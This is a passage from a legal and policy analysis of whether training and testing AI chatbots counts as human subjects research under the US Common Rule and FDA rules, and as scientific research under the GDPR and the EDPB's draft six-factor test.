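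By that reasoning every frontier model qualifies, since a chatbot is useful only if it can answer people whose words were not in its training data. However, the committee is rather quick to treat a tool that works on new cases as knowledge that holds for new cases. A spam filter also works on emails it has never seen, and few people would call it a contribution to knowledge. The Belmont commissioners had in mind theories, principles and statements of relationships, which are hard to find in a model's numerical settings. The comparison with diagnostic tests is also less helpful than it looks, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates those tests as medical products without needing to show that anyone is seeking general knowledge.

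SACHRP could only make recommendations, and it was terminated on March 31, 2025, according to a notice on the *SACHRP Committee* page of the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, still listed as an open issue whether the rule should apply when developers reuse people's identifiable private information to build AI applications.

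### Why publishing less looks less like research

To decide whether a project contributes to generalizable knowledge, many review boards look for a plan to share the results. Under Northeastern University's *Investigator Manual*, a project meets this test if the researchers intend to present or publish their findings. This shortcut does little harm in a university, where nearly everybody hopes to publish.

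The manual's test works badly for companies. Suppose two AI companies each run an experiment to see whether a warmer tone makes lonely users talk to a chatbot for longer. One plans to publish the result, and the other plans to keep it secret and use it in every later model. Only the first company is doing research under the manual's test, though users face the same risk in both cases and the public learns something only from the first. A laboratory can therefore avoid the research label by publishing less.

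The regulation doesn't require this result, because its definition of research depends on what the investigation is designed to do and does not mention publication. Iris Jenkins, who directs research integrity at Virginia Tech, made the point at a federal workshop summarized in OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024). In her simplest example, investigators compare how much people eat at one meal in front of a television and at another without it. That is research, she said, "whether or not it is published". Findings that a company keeps as a trade secret can also be generalizable knowledge.

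Still, design is hard to judge from outside, and a planned paper is often the best evidence of it. A board could instead ask whether the company means to use the finding beyond the product it tested. That standard would cover the secretive company in the example, but also much ordinary engineering, since developers routinely apply lessons from one model to the next.

For now, the question matters mostly when a company works with a university, because the rule seldom covers a company's own projects. It would matter much more if Congress extended the rule to private research and kept its current definition. Companies would then have a legal reason to say less about how their models affect people. Meyer and the other defenders of Facebook's study feared something similar in 2014.

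### Who counts as a human subject

If a board accepts that training is research, it must then decide whether the research involves a human subject, meaning a living individual "about whom" the investigator obtains information. A person qualifies if the investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction with them and then uses, studies or analyzes it. A person also qualifies, even without any contact, if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates their "identifiable private information".

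**Public web text.** A company that pretrains a model has no contact with Ines, so she is a subject only if her posts are identifiable private information. They are identifiable because she uses her real name. But information is private only if it concerns behavior in a setting where people can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded, or if someone gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public. The regulation's example is a medical record. Ines described her seizures on a page that anyone can open. She may have pictured only other patients reading it, but a board would struggle to find that she could reasonably expect her posts to stay private.

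Most web text is therefore excluded at this step, even when it reveals as much about someone's health as a medical record would. But if a thief had posted Ines's hospital file online, for example, or a relative had blogged about her diagnosis, she could fairly say that she expected the information to stay private.

SACHRP thought the regulation's line between public and private no longer matched what people would want protected. The committee argued that taking part in ordinary life now requires sharing information that people used to keep private, and it recommended a new definition. Jessica Vitak, who studies privacy at the University of Maryland, said at the OHRP workshop that in her experience people who use social media don't think of their data as public.

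The committee also pointed out that since the 2018 revision, the definition has covered investigators who "generate" identifiable private information. A researcher who combines datasets can work out things a person never disclosed. The committee worried about "virtual subjects", whom researchers could study without following the rules. A model might likewise infer from Ines's posts which drug she takes. It is unclear whether the company or the stranger who asked the model about her generates that information.

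**User conversations.** When Ines asks a chatbot about her medication, she gives information for a specific purpose and expects it to stay between her and the company, which can connect it to her account. Her messages therefore look like identifiable private information. The company's main reply would be that a training run isn't "about" her, because nobody is trying to learn anything about her.

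SACHRP considered a similar reply from a researcher who collects pictures of faces from websites to describe human faces in general. SACHRP said the regulation was never meant to require a separate finding that information is about a particular individual, and compared the pictures to blood samples that a laboratory collects to establish normal ranges. The donors are subjects even though nobody is interested in any one donor's result, and on this view Ines is a subject too.

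**Paid raters.** A company interacts with its raters by sending them tasks and instructions, so whether they are human subjects depends on whether the information it obtains is "about" them. Divyansh Kaushik, Zachary Lipton and Alex John London, in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, distinguish information about workers from information that merely comes from them. In one project they discuss, workers labeled the parts of speech in a text, which produced information about grammar rather than about the workers.

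Their main argument is that how we classify a task should depend on the task and not on who does it. Researchers on smaller projects often label the data themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves, so a hired worker doing the same labeling is not a subject either. Otherwise every member of every research team would be a subject, because team members constantly give one another information that goes into the research.

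The three authors agree that some workers are subjects. In one of Kaushik's own studies, some workers earned 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and others earned another 15 cents whenever their question fooled an AI model. The researchers compared what the two groups wrote to learn how the setup affected people's work. In another study, workers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analyzed deception by age and gender.

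Review boards disagree about what counts as human subjects research. Whittier College tells researchers that interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may not count. Loyola University's questions cover any interaction with participants if the researcher will present or publish the data, even if the data aren't about the participants.

Kaushik and his coauthors' argument fits labels with a right answer better than it fits much of the rating used to train chatbots. A rater might have to choose which of two messages would better comfort a grieving friend. There may be no correct answer, and the company wants to know what people prefer. An engineer could make the same choice, but if the company deliberately recruits raters from many countries because its engineers' tastes are unrepresentative, it is using the raters as a sample of a population,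 which is much closer to psychology. A review board might reasonably treat grammar labelers as staff and these raters as subjects, though many projects will involve both.

The "about" test also creates a loophole. One team can hire workers, use only information that comes from them, and release the dataset with anonymous worker numbers. A second team can then study the workers without contacting them or learning their names. Both projects may avoid review, though a single project doing the same things would need it. Kaushik and colleagues describe datasets released in this way that another team later used to train models to predict which worker had written a passage. They propose adding "releases" to the list of things an investigator does with information, so that the first team would need approval. A single team could still split its work into two proposals without releasing anything, so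 they also want boards to judge related studies together.

A company has an even easier route because it can keep the data and decide years later to study its raters. Kaushik and his coauthors do not want every worker classed as a subject, and for the others they rely on employment law and workplace safety rules.

**Live tests** fit the definition best. Intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment", and a company does this when it gives some users a different chatbot to record how they react. But the manipulation must be "for research purposes", so a company that denies doing research can also deny that it intervened.

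### The exemptions

Research on human subjects can still be exempt from most of the rule if it falls into a category that the drafters thought posed little danger. Kaushik and colleagues warn that researchers cannot declare their own studies exempt and must submit enough detail for a board to confirm the exemption.

The most important exemption for AI covers secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose. Research using identifiable private information is exempt if the information is "publicly available". This would apply to Ines's stolen hospital file, which was private but is now on the open web. The rules therefore exclude pretraining on public text at two separate steps.

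Secondary research is also exempt if investigators record the information so that nobody can readily tell who the subjects are, do not contact them, and will not try to re-identify them. A company might strip names and account numbers from chats and claim this exemption, but there are three difficulties:

- Ines may identify herself in the text, for example by naming her town, her doctor and her unusual diagnosis.
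- The company emails her and its chatbot talks to her every day, so it is debatable whether the investigator has no contact with her.
- A company that planned from the start to train on chats did not clearly collect them for some other purpose.

SACHRP thought these exemptions could cover much AI research, and that much of it was therefore legal even though it didn't adequately protect people. At the workshop, Jenkins gave the example of investigators who remove identifying details from private records, feed the records to an AI tool, and then argue that the study isn't about anybody. A board that considers this human subjects research may still find it exempt, and Jenkins suspected that boards treat such cases inconsistently.

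Removing names also protects people less than it used to. Benjamin Silverman, who chairs review boards at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, told the workshop that AI can match scattered datasets to pick out individuals, so anonymizing data may give "a false sense of security". Under the rule, federal agencies must reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years. In 2022 SACHRP said this review was overdue.

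Paid raters could fall under an exemption for surveys if the company records their answers without names or if disclosing those answers could not reasonably harm them. Another exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand. These interventions must be brief, harmless and unlikely to offend or embarrass anyone. Comparing two soup recipes would probably qualify, but reading descriptions of child abuse all day would not.

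SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) explains that this exemption is for research where a board's review would add little protection. Users must agree beforehand to take part, and also to being misled if the researchers will mislead them. Companies seldom tell users about live tests, and some users are children, whom the exemption does not cover. So although most live tests of a chatbot's tone might seem to fit the exemption, live tests are the hardest of the four activities to exempt.

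HHS may widen the exemptions. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) reported in September that the department had listed a forthcoming rule because it thinks the present framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". In *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards*, a campaign newsletter piece, butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid (2026) say the plan would let more researchers bypass review boards and would lower the standard for consent. Both newsletters oppose the plan, and the final rule could differ from their descriptions.

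Some training on user conversations would not be exempt. Even then, SACHRP expected boards to treat studies of this kind as minimal risk, approve them through a faster procedure and waive consent. In Ines's case, one experienced reviewer might check the company's privacy precautions without anyone asking for her consent.

### Whether the rule covers the company

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, but only if that agency has taken formal steps to apply the rule. A company's experiments do not come under the rule just because an agency oversees the company for some other reason. A company that trains a model with its own money is therefore normally outside the rule, whatever the answers to the earlier questions.

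Federal money could change that. Georgia Southern University's *Federal Common Rule (Federal Policy) subscribing agencies* (2023) lists the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation among the agencies that apply the Common Rule, and FindLaw publishes the Energy Department's version. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for its own missions.

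A government contract is unlikely to bring a laboratory's general training under the Common Rule, because the duty to comply covers the work the government supports, not everything the contractor does. OHRP's *Assurance Process FAQs* explains that an institution must promise in writing to comply if it takes part in non-exempt human subjects research that the health department conducts or supports. If the Defense Department paid a company to test a chatbot on recruits, the test could well be covered, unless it was an authorized national security operation, which the definition of research excludes. Adapting an existing model for military planning might involve no human subjects at all. A contract that paid for part of a general training run would be a harder case, and the answer would depend on its terms.

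Agency heads make the final decision on whether the rule covers an activity. They may also require compliance for other activities they support or regulate, so an agency could make this a condition of an AI contract. The rule also leaves state laws in place, so Maryland can apply its requirements to privately funded research.

| Question under the Common Rule | Pretraining on web text | Paid raters | Training on conversations | Live tests |
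| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systematic investigation? | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge? | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Depends on whether the company seeks a finding beyond one product |
| Human subjects? | Mostly no, because the text is public | Yes if the company studies the raters, otherwise disputed | Probably, if the chats are identifiable | Yes, if the test is research |
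| Exempt? | Mostly yes, even for private facts that are now public | Often, but not for disturbing material | Possibly, if the company removes identities | Rarely, because users have not agreed |
| Covered when the company pays? | No | No | No | No |

Because of the bottom row, the other four rows have no practical effect for most companies today. They would matter if a university, a federal agency or a state law made the rule apply. In that case, people in live tests would have the strongest claim to its protection, and people who wrote public web text would have the weakest.

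### Medical software and the FDA

For a medical product, the FDA's rules can cover training that the Common Rule does not. Marshall University's guidance for its researchers explains that research under the FDA's rules is any experiment that involves a test article, such as a new drug or device, and one or more human subjects. The researchers need not be seeking generalizable knowledge, so a company cannot avoid the rules by keeping its results secret. The rules also apply regardless of who funds the experiment.

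The difference extends to de-identified data. *Research Involving Super Intelligence* is guidance from the National Institutes of Health, and its title follows an executive order telling agencies to use that phrase for AI. It states that the FDA's regulations do not distinguish between identifiable and de-identified data and treat the data itself as a human subject, much like a biological specimen. A researcher who trains a model on human data to detect who might develop a disease therefore needs board review, even during training and when nobody can tell whose data they are.

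So a company that used Ines's anonymized messages to build software for predicting seizures would probably need a board's approval, while a company that used the same messages to improve a general chatbot would not. The difference is intended use, because software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress excluded some software that gives advice on treatment, but only if it supports health professionals who can check the basis for the advice themselves, so a chatbot that advises a patient directly would not qualify. But its maker can usually avoid the question of whether it is a medical device by not marketing it for medical purposes, even if many people use it that way.

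Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told the 2024 workshop that the FDA had authorized 950 AI-based devices, typically without requiring clinical evidence. Congress has instructed the health secretary to reconcile the FDA's rules with the Common Rule as far as possible. The FDA proposed changes in September 2022 but, according to the Congressional Research Service, had not finalized them by April 2026.

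### What machine-learning researchers do in practice

According to McKee, roughly 9% of the papers at the NeurIPS and AAAI conferences from 2021 to 2023 involved collecting data from people. Many of these papers do not mention ethics review. Pay matters a lot to raters, but McKee found it reported in only 34% of these papers at NeurIPS and 19% at AAAI.

Mentions of ethics review are rarer still in research on language. Kaushik and his coauthors cite a count of 703 papers that used crowdworkers and appeared at leading conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 of them, about 2%, mentioned a review board's approval or exemption. The research in the other 689 may still have followed the rules. If Kaushik and his coauthors are right, many of those papers involved workers who were not subjects. But readers can't tell from most of these papers whether anyone had considered the question.

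NeurIPS now has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about review board approval for research with human subjects. A typical answer might resemble a footnote in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether 13 language models give more weight to reliable sources than to unreliable ones and surveyed 299 American users about how a model ought to behave. The researchers' university review board found the survey exempt from ongoing oversight, which was sensible because the survey was harmless. That decision did not cover the people whose writing had gone into the 13 models, since they were not part of the study, and the checklist does not cover them either.

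Donella Comeau, vice chair of the Mass General Brigham board, told a conference in December 2023 that boards reviewing AI projects often don't get complete disclosures, partly because of proprietary concerns, according to the trade newsletter Report on Research Compliance (2024). She said boards treat most AI research like any other study and may class it as minimal risk or exempt. An audience member asked whether the rules need to change, since researchers mostly assemble datasets without consent after removing the names. Comeau replied that boards could start asking medical researchers to get consent for the data they use to build models, but that this "is not something that we can require of everyone", and gave industry as an example.

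## Whether training is scientific research under European data protection law

The Common Rule seldom covers training runs that an American company pays for itself, so the company rarely needs to know whether they are research. The GDPR, however, covers any company that handles Ines's posts or chats, whatever its business. The company needs a legal basis, has to tell people what it is doing with their data, and has to respond when they object. Several of these duties are lighter if the company is doing scientific research. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) proposed a test for telling research from other uses of data, but it did not say how the test applies to training a model.

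### What the GDPR grants to researchers

| | Ordinary rule | Rule for scientific research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuse for a new purpose | The controller checks that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, unless the person consents or a law permits the reuse | The law presumes that the purposes are compatible |
| Storage | The controller keeps identifiable data only as long as its purpose requires | The controller may keep them longer if it will use them solely for research or a few similar purposes |
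| Requests for erasure | The controller erases data it no longer needs, or has no overriding reason to keep after an objection | The controller may refuse if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it |
| Objections | A controller relying on legitimate interest stops unless it has compelling reasons to continue | The controller may refuse if it needs the data for a task in the public interest |
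| Notices to people whose data came from elsewhere | The controller tells each person, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | The same exception applies, and lawmakers had research particularly in mind |

A developer would want the first of these mainly for chats. Ines gave the company her question about epilepsy medication to get an answer. Before training on it, the company would ordinarily have to ask how closely the two purposes are linked, what she could expect, how sensitive the information is, and how the reuse might affect her. If training is research, the company can skip these questions, several of which would count against it when the chat is about someone's health.

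The presumption doesn't help with text that a crawler gathers for training, because training is then the original purpose. It could help a developer that buys text, though. Suppose the owner of Ines's forum licenses its archive to an AI company. The owner collected the posts to run a forum, so this is a new use. But the EDPB writes in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) that neither side has to assess compatibility if the recipient wants the data for its own scientific research.

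Both would still need a legal basis. Using health data must also meet a separate condition, such as explicit consent, a national research law, or the person having manifestly made the information public. Ines's forum posts might meet the last condition, but her chats don't.

Developers want to store data for longer because they reuse much of the same text for one model after another. Calling training research would help them less than it seems to, because the GDPR allows longer storage only for data processed "solely" for research or similar purposes. The Board's draft also rules out keeping data for research in general, without a particular field in mind, and requires regular reviews of whether the controller still needs the data. Manab asks how the storage exception could apply to datasets that companies keep indefinitely to retrain a commercial product. Under the GDPR's wording it probably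 can't, since the company would be using the same copy of Ines's posts to build something it sells.

The exception for erasure requests appeals to developers for a different reason. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary published on the law firm Squire Patton Boggs's blog, Privacy World, points out that the Board itself accepts that nobody can at present really delete personal data from a trained model. A developer that had to honor every request in full might have to retrain the model from scratch, and it could plausibly argue that this would seriously impair the project.

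It would be much harder to justify keeping Ines's posts in the dataset for the next model. If her writing is one part in 100 million, removing it impairs nothing. The EDPB's factsheet *Scientific research* (2026) gives an example of a justified refusal. A programmer who has changed first names asks an institute that studies the history of a piece of open-source software to erase the old name. The institute may refuse because it studies the record of who contributed what.

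Meta (2026), which trains its own AI models, told the Board in the consultation that controllers should be able to take into account the cumulative effect of all the requests they might get, not only the effect of one. This is a fair point for a patient registry, where the people who leave may differ from those who stay. It is less persuasive for web text, which developers already filter heavily for quality.

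Private developers would benefit less from the right to refuse objections. The Board's draft makes this right depend on a public interest task under EU or national law, and few chatbot companies could point to a law that gives them one. The factsheet adds that controllers must read the exceptions narrowly and decide case by case.

Notices matter most for pretraining, because the developer has no contact with the people who wrote the text. In another draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the EDPB wrote in July that controllers not doing research or similar work should not routinely rely on the disproportionate-effort exception to the notice requirement. Privacy World concludes that the EDPB has essentially reserved the exception for purposes that commercial training does not serve.

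That goes too far, because in one of the July draft's examples a developer that isn't described as doing research uses the exception successfully. It collects forum and social media posts that go back 20 years and contain no direct identifiers, leaves out pages on which people are directly identifiable, and publishes a notice on its website. In a contrasting example, a developer takes recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses it has, and must tell each of them. Ines falls between the two, because she posts on an open forum but under her real name. A developer that followed the first example exactly would have left her out.

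All these privileges depend on Article 89 of the GDPR, which requires safeguards for the people concerned. Under the Board's draft, researchers should use anonymous data if it is good enough, and otherwise pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names. They may use directly identifying data only where this is strictly necessary and proportionate. Depending on the risk, they may also need independent ethical oversight, a secure computing environment, confidentiality agreements or limits on further use.

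A developer has no interest in who Ines is, so on this view it should remove her name from her posts. This is difficult at the scale of the web. A program that removed every name would also remove the names of presidents and novelists, which a useful model has to know, and a program that tried to remove only private people's names would make mistakes.

CIPL, a think tank within the law firm Hunton that is partly funded by more than 80 member companies, objects to any fixed order in its *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2026). It wants the choice to depend on the research and its actual risks. Ethical oversight is only one of the possible safeguards in the Board's draft, so a company could qualify for the lighter rules without a committee of the kind a university has.

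### The test in Guidelines 1/2026

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. Recital 159, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede them, calls for a broad interpretation that includes "technological development and demonstration", applied research and privately funded research. On those words alone, a developer has a good case, since training a model is technological development and the company pays for it privately. The Board replies that nobody may stretch the concept beyond its common meaning and that the research must be genuinely scientific. It offers six factors for deciding whether it is:

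1. The researchers work methodically and systematically, normally by testing a hypothesis, though a stated objective will do for exploratory work.
2. They follow the ethical standards of their field, which include respect for autonomy, consent to take part, accountability and oversight.
3. They aim for verifiable results, open their methods, data and conclusions to criticism, and share what they find, subject to legitimate limits such as trade secrets.
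4. They are qualified and independent, with the freedom to choose their questions and methods and to publish.
5. They aim to contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, even if they also have commercial aims.
6. The work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

A controller that meets all six factors can presume that it is doing scientific research. Otherwise, it must justify the claim and be able to demonstrate it. The Board says the claim is more likely to succeed when more factors are present, but it gives no minimum number.

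In the Board's first example of how the factors apply, a drug company runs a clinical trial for a rare disease. The trial has a hired team of qualified researchers, an ethics committee and a plan to publish, and it qualifies as scientific research.

The second concerns a start-up, GSPM AI, that wants to study bias in generative AI models. It applies to a foundation that only funds projects with established methods, ethical review and public results. The start-up forms a joint group with a university faculty, the university's ethics board reviews the plan, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The start-up may still use the results commercially. The Board calls this scientific research, though it matches the project to five of the six factors and does not discuss the sixth.

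In the third example, a retailer analyzes its online customers' purchases and visits to guide its marketing. Its own marketing staff do the work, nobody outside the company sees the results or reviews the project, and the only aim is commercial. This is not scientific research, even if the statistical analysis is careful.

The start-up differs from the retailer mostly in the involvement of outsiders. A foundation set conditions for the start-up's work, a university supplied researchers, an ethics board could have refused approval, and other scientists could read the paper. A frontier developer resembles the start-up in its subject and staff, but it is often closer to the retailer in who can check its work.

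The EDPB (2026) announced the draft on April 16 and took comments until June 25. By early December 2026 it had not published a final version. This is not unusual, since the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on legitimate interest, took from October 2024 to November 2026. The factors may change in the final version, and even final guidelines do not bind the courts.

### A frontier training run against the six factors

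A developer has a decent case on method. Its engineers plan the run, choose the data based on smaller trials, and measure the outcome. Manab doubts that this is enough, because companies design pretraining to make a model as capable as possible, not to test a hypothesis that could turn out false. CIPL answers that AI researchers commonly refine their hypotheses as they go, and it asks the Board to confirm that its allowance for exploratory work covers them. The draft arguably covers them already. But the stated objective still has to be a research objective, and "make the next model better at coding" could equally be a product objective. The small trials meet this factor more easily than the large run does.

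The ethical standards are harder to apply, because it isn't obvious what the field's standards are. The draft refers to consent, and nobody asked Ines for hers, but that doesn't necessarily rule out pretraining. Researchers don't always need consent. In one of the draft's examples, a private institute relies on legitimate interest to collect public social media posts and study how people write a dialect, and the Board treats this as scientific research. CIPL has a point when it asks the Board to insert "where applicable" before the mention of consent.

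That leaves accountability and oversight, for which a developer could point to its privacy assessments and internal safety reviews. But McKee found that many machine-learning papers involving people don't mention ethical review, so a company that followed the field's usual practice might have very little to show. It would have a much better claim if it sent its data plan to an independent committee before training, and nothing technical prevents this.

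Secrecy is a serious problem under the third factor. Manab notes that most developers do not disclose their training data, weights and methods, even when they publish a paper about part of the system. CIPL replies that companies open their work to scrutiny through patents, industry benchmarks and conference talks, and the draft allows them to protect trade secrets.

These substitutes aren't equally good. A patent has to describe the invention well enough for others to carry it out. A benchmark score lets outsiders check what a finished model can do, but not whether the developer has correctly explained why. A company that trained on a secret mixture of texts and announced a record score would give other scientists almost nothing to criticize except the score.

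A developer that released its weights, its method and a full account of its data would have a far stronger case. But it could not simply publish the dataset. The Board warns that publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only in certain fields or with consent. Publishing the dataset would also spread Ines's posts further.

Publishing strengthens a company's claim to be doing scientific research under the EDPB's test, whereas an American review board that looks for a plan to publish gives a company a reason to keep its findings private. A developer otherwise subject to the Common Rule that wanted to avoid it and still use the GDPR's research exceptions would have to decide how much to publish.

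Independence is probably the weakest point in a developer's claim. The company's staff may well be qualified, since the Board accepts proven experience as well as a doctorate. The Board also accepts that a for-profit company can do independent research, but CIPL argues that in business, developing proprietary models is inherently part of the "corporate product roadmap", and that the Board should explain how a company can still meet the independence factor.

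Someone working to a product roadmap doesn't choose the research question, and usually can't publish an unwelcome answer without the employer's permission. Manab goes further and doubts that a developer that also sells the model can qualify as doing scientific research at all, because its research and product development can't be meaningfully separated.

The drug trial shows that a commercial stake does not necessarily disqualify a project as research. The drug company stands to profit if its drug works, but the Board still counts its researchers as independent. They keep their independence because the plan is fixed in advance, an ethics committee has seen it, and the results go to a journal. A training run usually has none of these safeguards. Its engineers can change the data and the targets along the way, and they should if they want a good product.

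Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can cite their professed public missions as evidence of their objectives. The Board allows mixed motives, and the retailer in its third example failed because its aim was solely commercial. But the factor mentions knowledge as well as wellbeing. A company may improve many people's lives by selling them a useful chatbot, as a carmaker does by selling safer cars, without sharing what it learned.

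CIPL wants the Board to delete the word "wellbeing", arguing that data protection authorities are not competent to judge what is good for society. It may be right about their competence, but the deletion would not help AI developers. General knowledge would be the only aim left, and a secretive developer can more easily show that its users are satisfied than that it has contributed to general knowledge.

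The last factor is the easiest to meet, because training a model at a new scale or by a new method applies existing knowledge in a novel way almost by definition. Models can also be scientific instruments. Manab mentions Centaur as a sign that such models are becoming a standard tool in the behavioral sciences. Researchers built it by further training an existing model on ten million choices from 160 published psychology experiments. A routine update that gives an old model more recent news does much less to meet this factor. The Board also suggests that independent experts can assess a project's merit, but frontier developers rarely ask outsiders to do that before a training run.

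On this reading, a typical frontier run could not use the presumption, because it would fall short on openness and independence. The developer would have to prove that it deserves an exception. It might succeed, since the Board didn't make any factor essential, but a national authority would have good grounds to refuse.

Live tests have a weaker claim than pretraining to count as scientific research under the GDPR. The company compares two versions of its product on its own customers, tells nobody, and uses the result to decide which version to ship. This closely resembles the retailer's customer analysis. In the factsheet, the Board tells organizations to ask whether a project is "purely an internal data analytics exercise", and most live tests are. Of the four activities, live tests most resemble a psychology experiment and best fit the Common Rule's definitions of research on people, yet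 they are among the least likely to receive the GDPR's research privileges. That seems right, because the people in them need more protection, not less.

### Safety studies by the same company

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot encourages patients to stop taking their medication. Its safety team writes a plan, gets approval from a university's ethics board, removes names from a sample of chats that may include Ines's, analyzes them with two outside academics, and publishes the result even if it is unfavorable. The study looks much like the Board's example of the start-up that studied bias, and it would probably meet all six factors. The developer could then reuse the chats without comparing the new purpose with the original one, but it would still need a legal basis and a permission to use the health information in them.

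OpenAI's 2025 trial with the MIT Media Lab shows that such studies are feasible. The accompanying software analysis of ordinary conversations would need a closer look, because those users had not joined any study. But the case for calling that analysis scientific research is still far stronger than the case for the run that trained the model.

A training run doesn't count as scientific research just because the company's safety study of the model does. The Board extends the research rules to "ancillary" work such as extracting, filtering and labeling data, but says that this work should have a clear scientific objective of its own. A developer might argue that pretraining is ancillary because its safety researchers need a model to study, but a company that would have trained the model anyway to sell it can hardly claim that it trained it for safety research.

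Some training does have such an objective. A team might train several small models on text with more and fewer duplicates to find out how repetition affects memorization, and publish what it learns. Similarly, the dialect institute in the Board's draft reuses the social media posts from its first project to develop a spelling app. The Board presumes this reuse is compatible because the institute will use the app to study how people's writing improves. Building a tool from people's posts can therefore be scientific research if the tool is used for a study.

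If data collected for research later go into a commercial product, the controller has to carry out the ordinary compatibility test. A developer that kept chats for a safety study and then gave them to the engineers training its next model could not rely on the presumption of compatibility for research for the second use. An outsider would find such reuse hard to check, since both teams may work in the same building on the same servers.

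### Objections from both sides

Manab criticizes the Board mainly for not addressing model training. The bias example doesn't address it either, because the Board never says that the start-up trains a model on personal data. Training determines whose information goes into the model and may be impossible to remove.

Manab also objects to the way the factors add up. Because meeting more factors strengthens a claim, a company that is weak on independence can compensate with an ethics board's approval, which shows only that somebody checked the protocol. Manab thinks the start-up in the bias example did this. A company that examines its own product for bias has an interest in the result, and the Board did not ask how the start-up kept that interest from influencing its choice of questions. Manab therefore wants controllers in contested cases to demonstrate their independence with particular rigor.

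The bias example is somewhat better than this suggests, because the start-up's money came from a foundation that left the methods and hypotheses to the researchers, and half of the group came from a university. Both facts bear directly on independence. The draft also doesn't let a company offset a weakness automatically, since a controller that misses even one factor bears the burden of justification. Manab's worry is still reasonable when no foundation or university is involved, because an authority short of time might count five factors out of six and look no further. Requiring more proof of independence would address that, and the drug trial suggests that serious commercial researchers could provide it.

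Manab also objects that the controller applies the factors once, at the start, and never has to reconsider as it becomes more commercial. The draft is unclear on this. The Board says that a controller relying on the research rules must be able to demonstrate its research purpose and must regularly review stored data. That could imply a continuing duty to reassess, but a company whose lawyers settled the question in 2018 would have little reason to reopen it unless the Board states that duty plainly.

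CIPL and Meta think the test is too strict. They argue that EU lawmakers have defined research broadly for decades and that the Board has no power to add requirements such as publication or independence. Both cite a 2016 directive that defines research as creative, systematic work to increase knowledge and devise new applications. Meta adds that work with mixed commercial and social aims should qualify, and that unpublished work can still be scientific.

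The 2016 directive is a poor model for defining research in the GDPR. It sets the conditions on which foreign researchers, students and some others may enter and live in the EU, so a generous definition there helps a chemist from Brazil get a residence permit without reducing anyone else's rights. In the GDPR, such a definition reduces what Ines can demand from a company that holds her data, which is a reason to ask more of the company first. The Board has already accepted commercial motives and trade secrets in its draft, which addresses part of the industry's complaint.

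The argument from Recital 159 is stronger because the recital is part of the GDPR and mentions technological development, which a company can do without being independent or publishing its results. A court might decide that the Board has narrowed the concept too far. CIPL is also right to fear that "indicative" factors will become conditions. In its June factsheet, the Board already tells organizations to document how their project "meets the six key criteria".

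The two sides' requests overlap. Manab asks for a worked example of a commercial developer training a model on personal data, and CIPL asks for examples of commercial research and a clear statement on iterative AI work. They would disagree about what such an example should conclude, but either conclusion would give developers more guidance than the present draft does.

The Board's July draft on scraping treats legitimate interest as the usual legal basis and does not apply the six factors, which suggests that the Board sees most training as ordinary commercial activity. The draft does not rule out that some training is scientific research. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the Board recommends that developers of general-purpose models state their objective, for instance whether it is commercial or scientific research. A developer could therefore still claim that its training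 is scientific research, but would have to defend that claim.

The Digital Omnibus, a pending bill to simplify EU digital law, would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR itself, which could replace the current test. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe, an association of research organizations, asks legislators to define research by its nature and methods rather than by the innovation expected from it. Under such a definition, a model's usefulness would do little to show that training it was research.

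## How legislators and courts have tried to settle the definition

EU law has given researchers special treatment since at least 1992, but no binding provision has defined scientific research. Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?*, a post on a copyright law blog, collects lawmakers' hints about what the term means. The most important one for AI is a recital to the Data Governance Act of 2022, which excludes research that a company conducts "with the aim of developing, enhancing or optimising products or services". Hardly any frontier training run would count as research under that wording, but the recital applies only to that Act, which deals with data sharing.

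### The Commission's proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. The new Article 4(38), which Wyber (2026) quotes in full in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, begins with "any research which can also support innovation", such as technological development and demonstration. Because that wording is circular, the conditions that follow have to set the limits. The research must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

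Most of this resembles the six-factor test that the European Data Protection Board published five months later. But the Commission did not include independence and openness, the two factors on which a typical frontier run falls short. A developer that needed to argue for an exception under the Board's test would therefore have a decent case under Article 4(38), though its secrecy would still count against it.

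Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers* points out that the Commission's own package also uses more than one definition, with different wording proposed for the GDPR and the Data Act.

### The Council drops the definition and brings it back

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, must both agree to the Commission's proposal. The first Council drafts went against the Commission. EDRi, a network of digital rights organizations, welcomed the removal of the research definition in March (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

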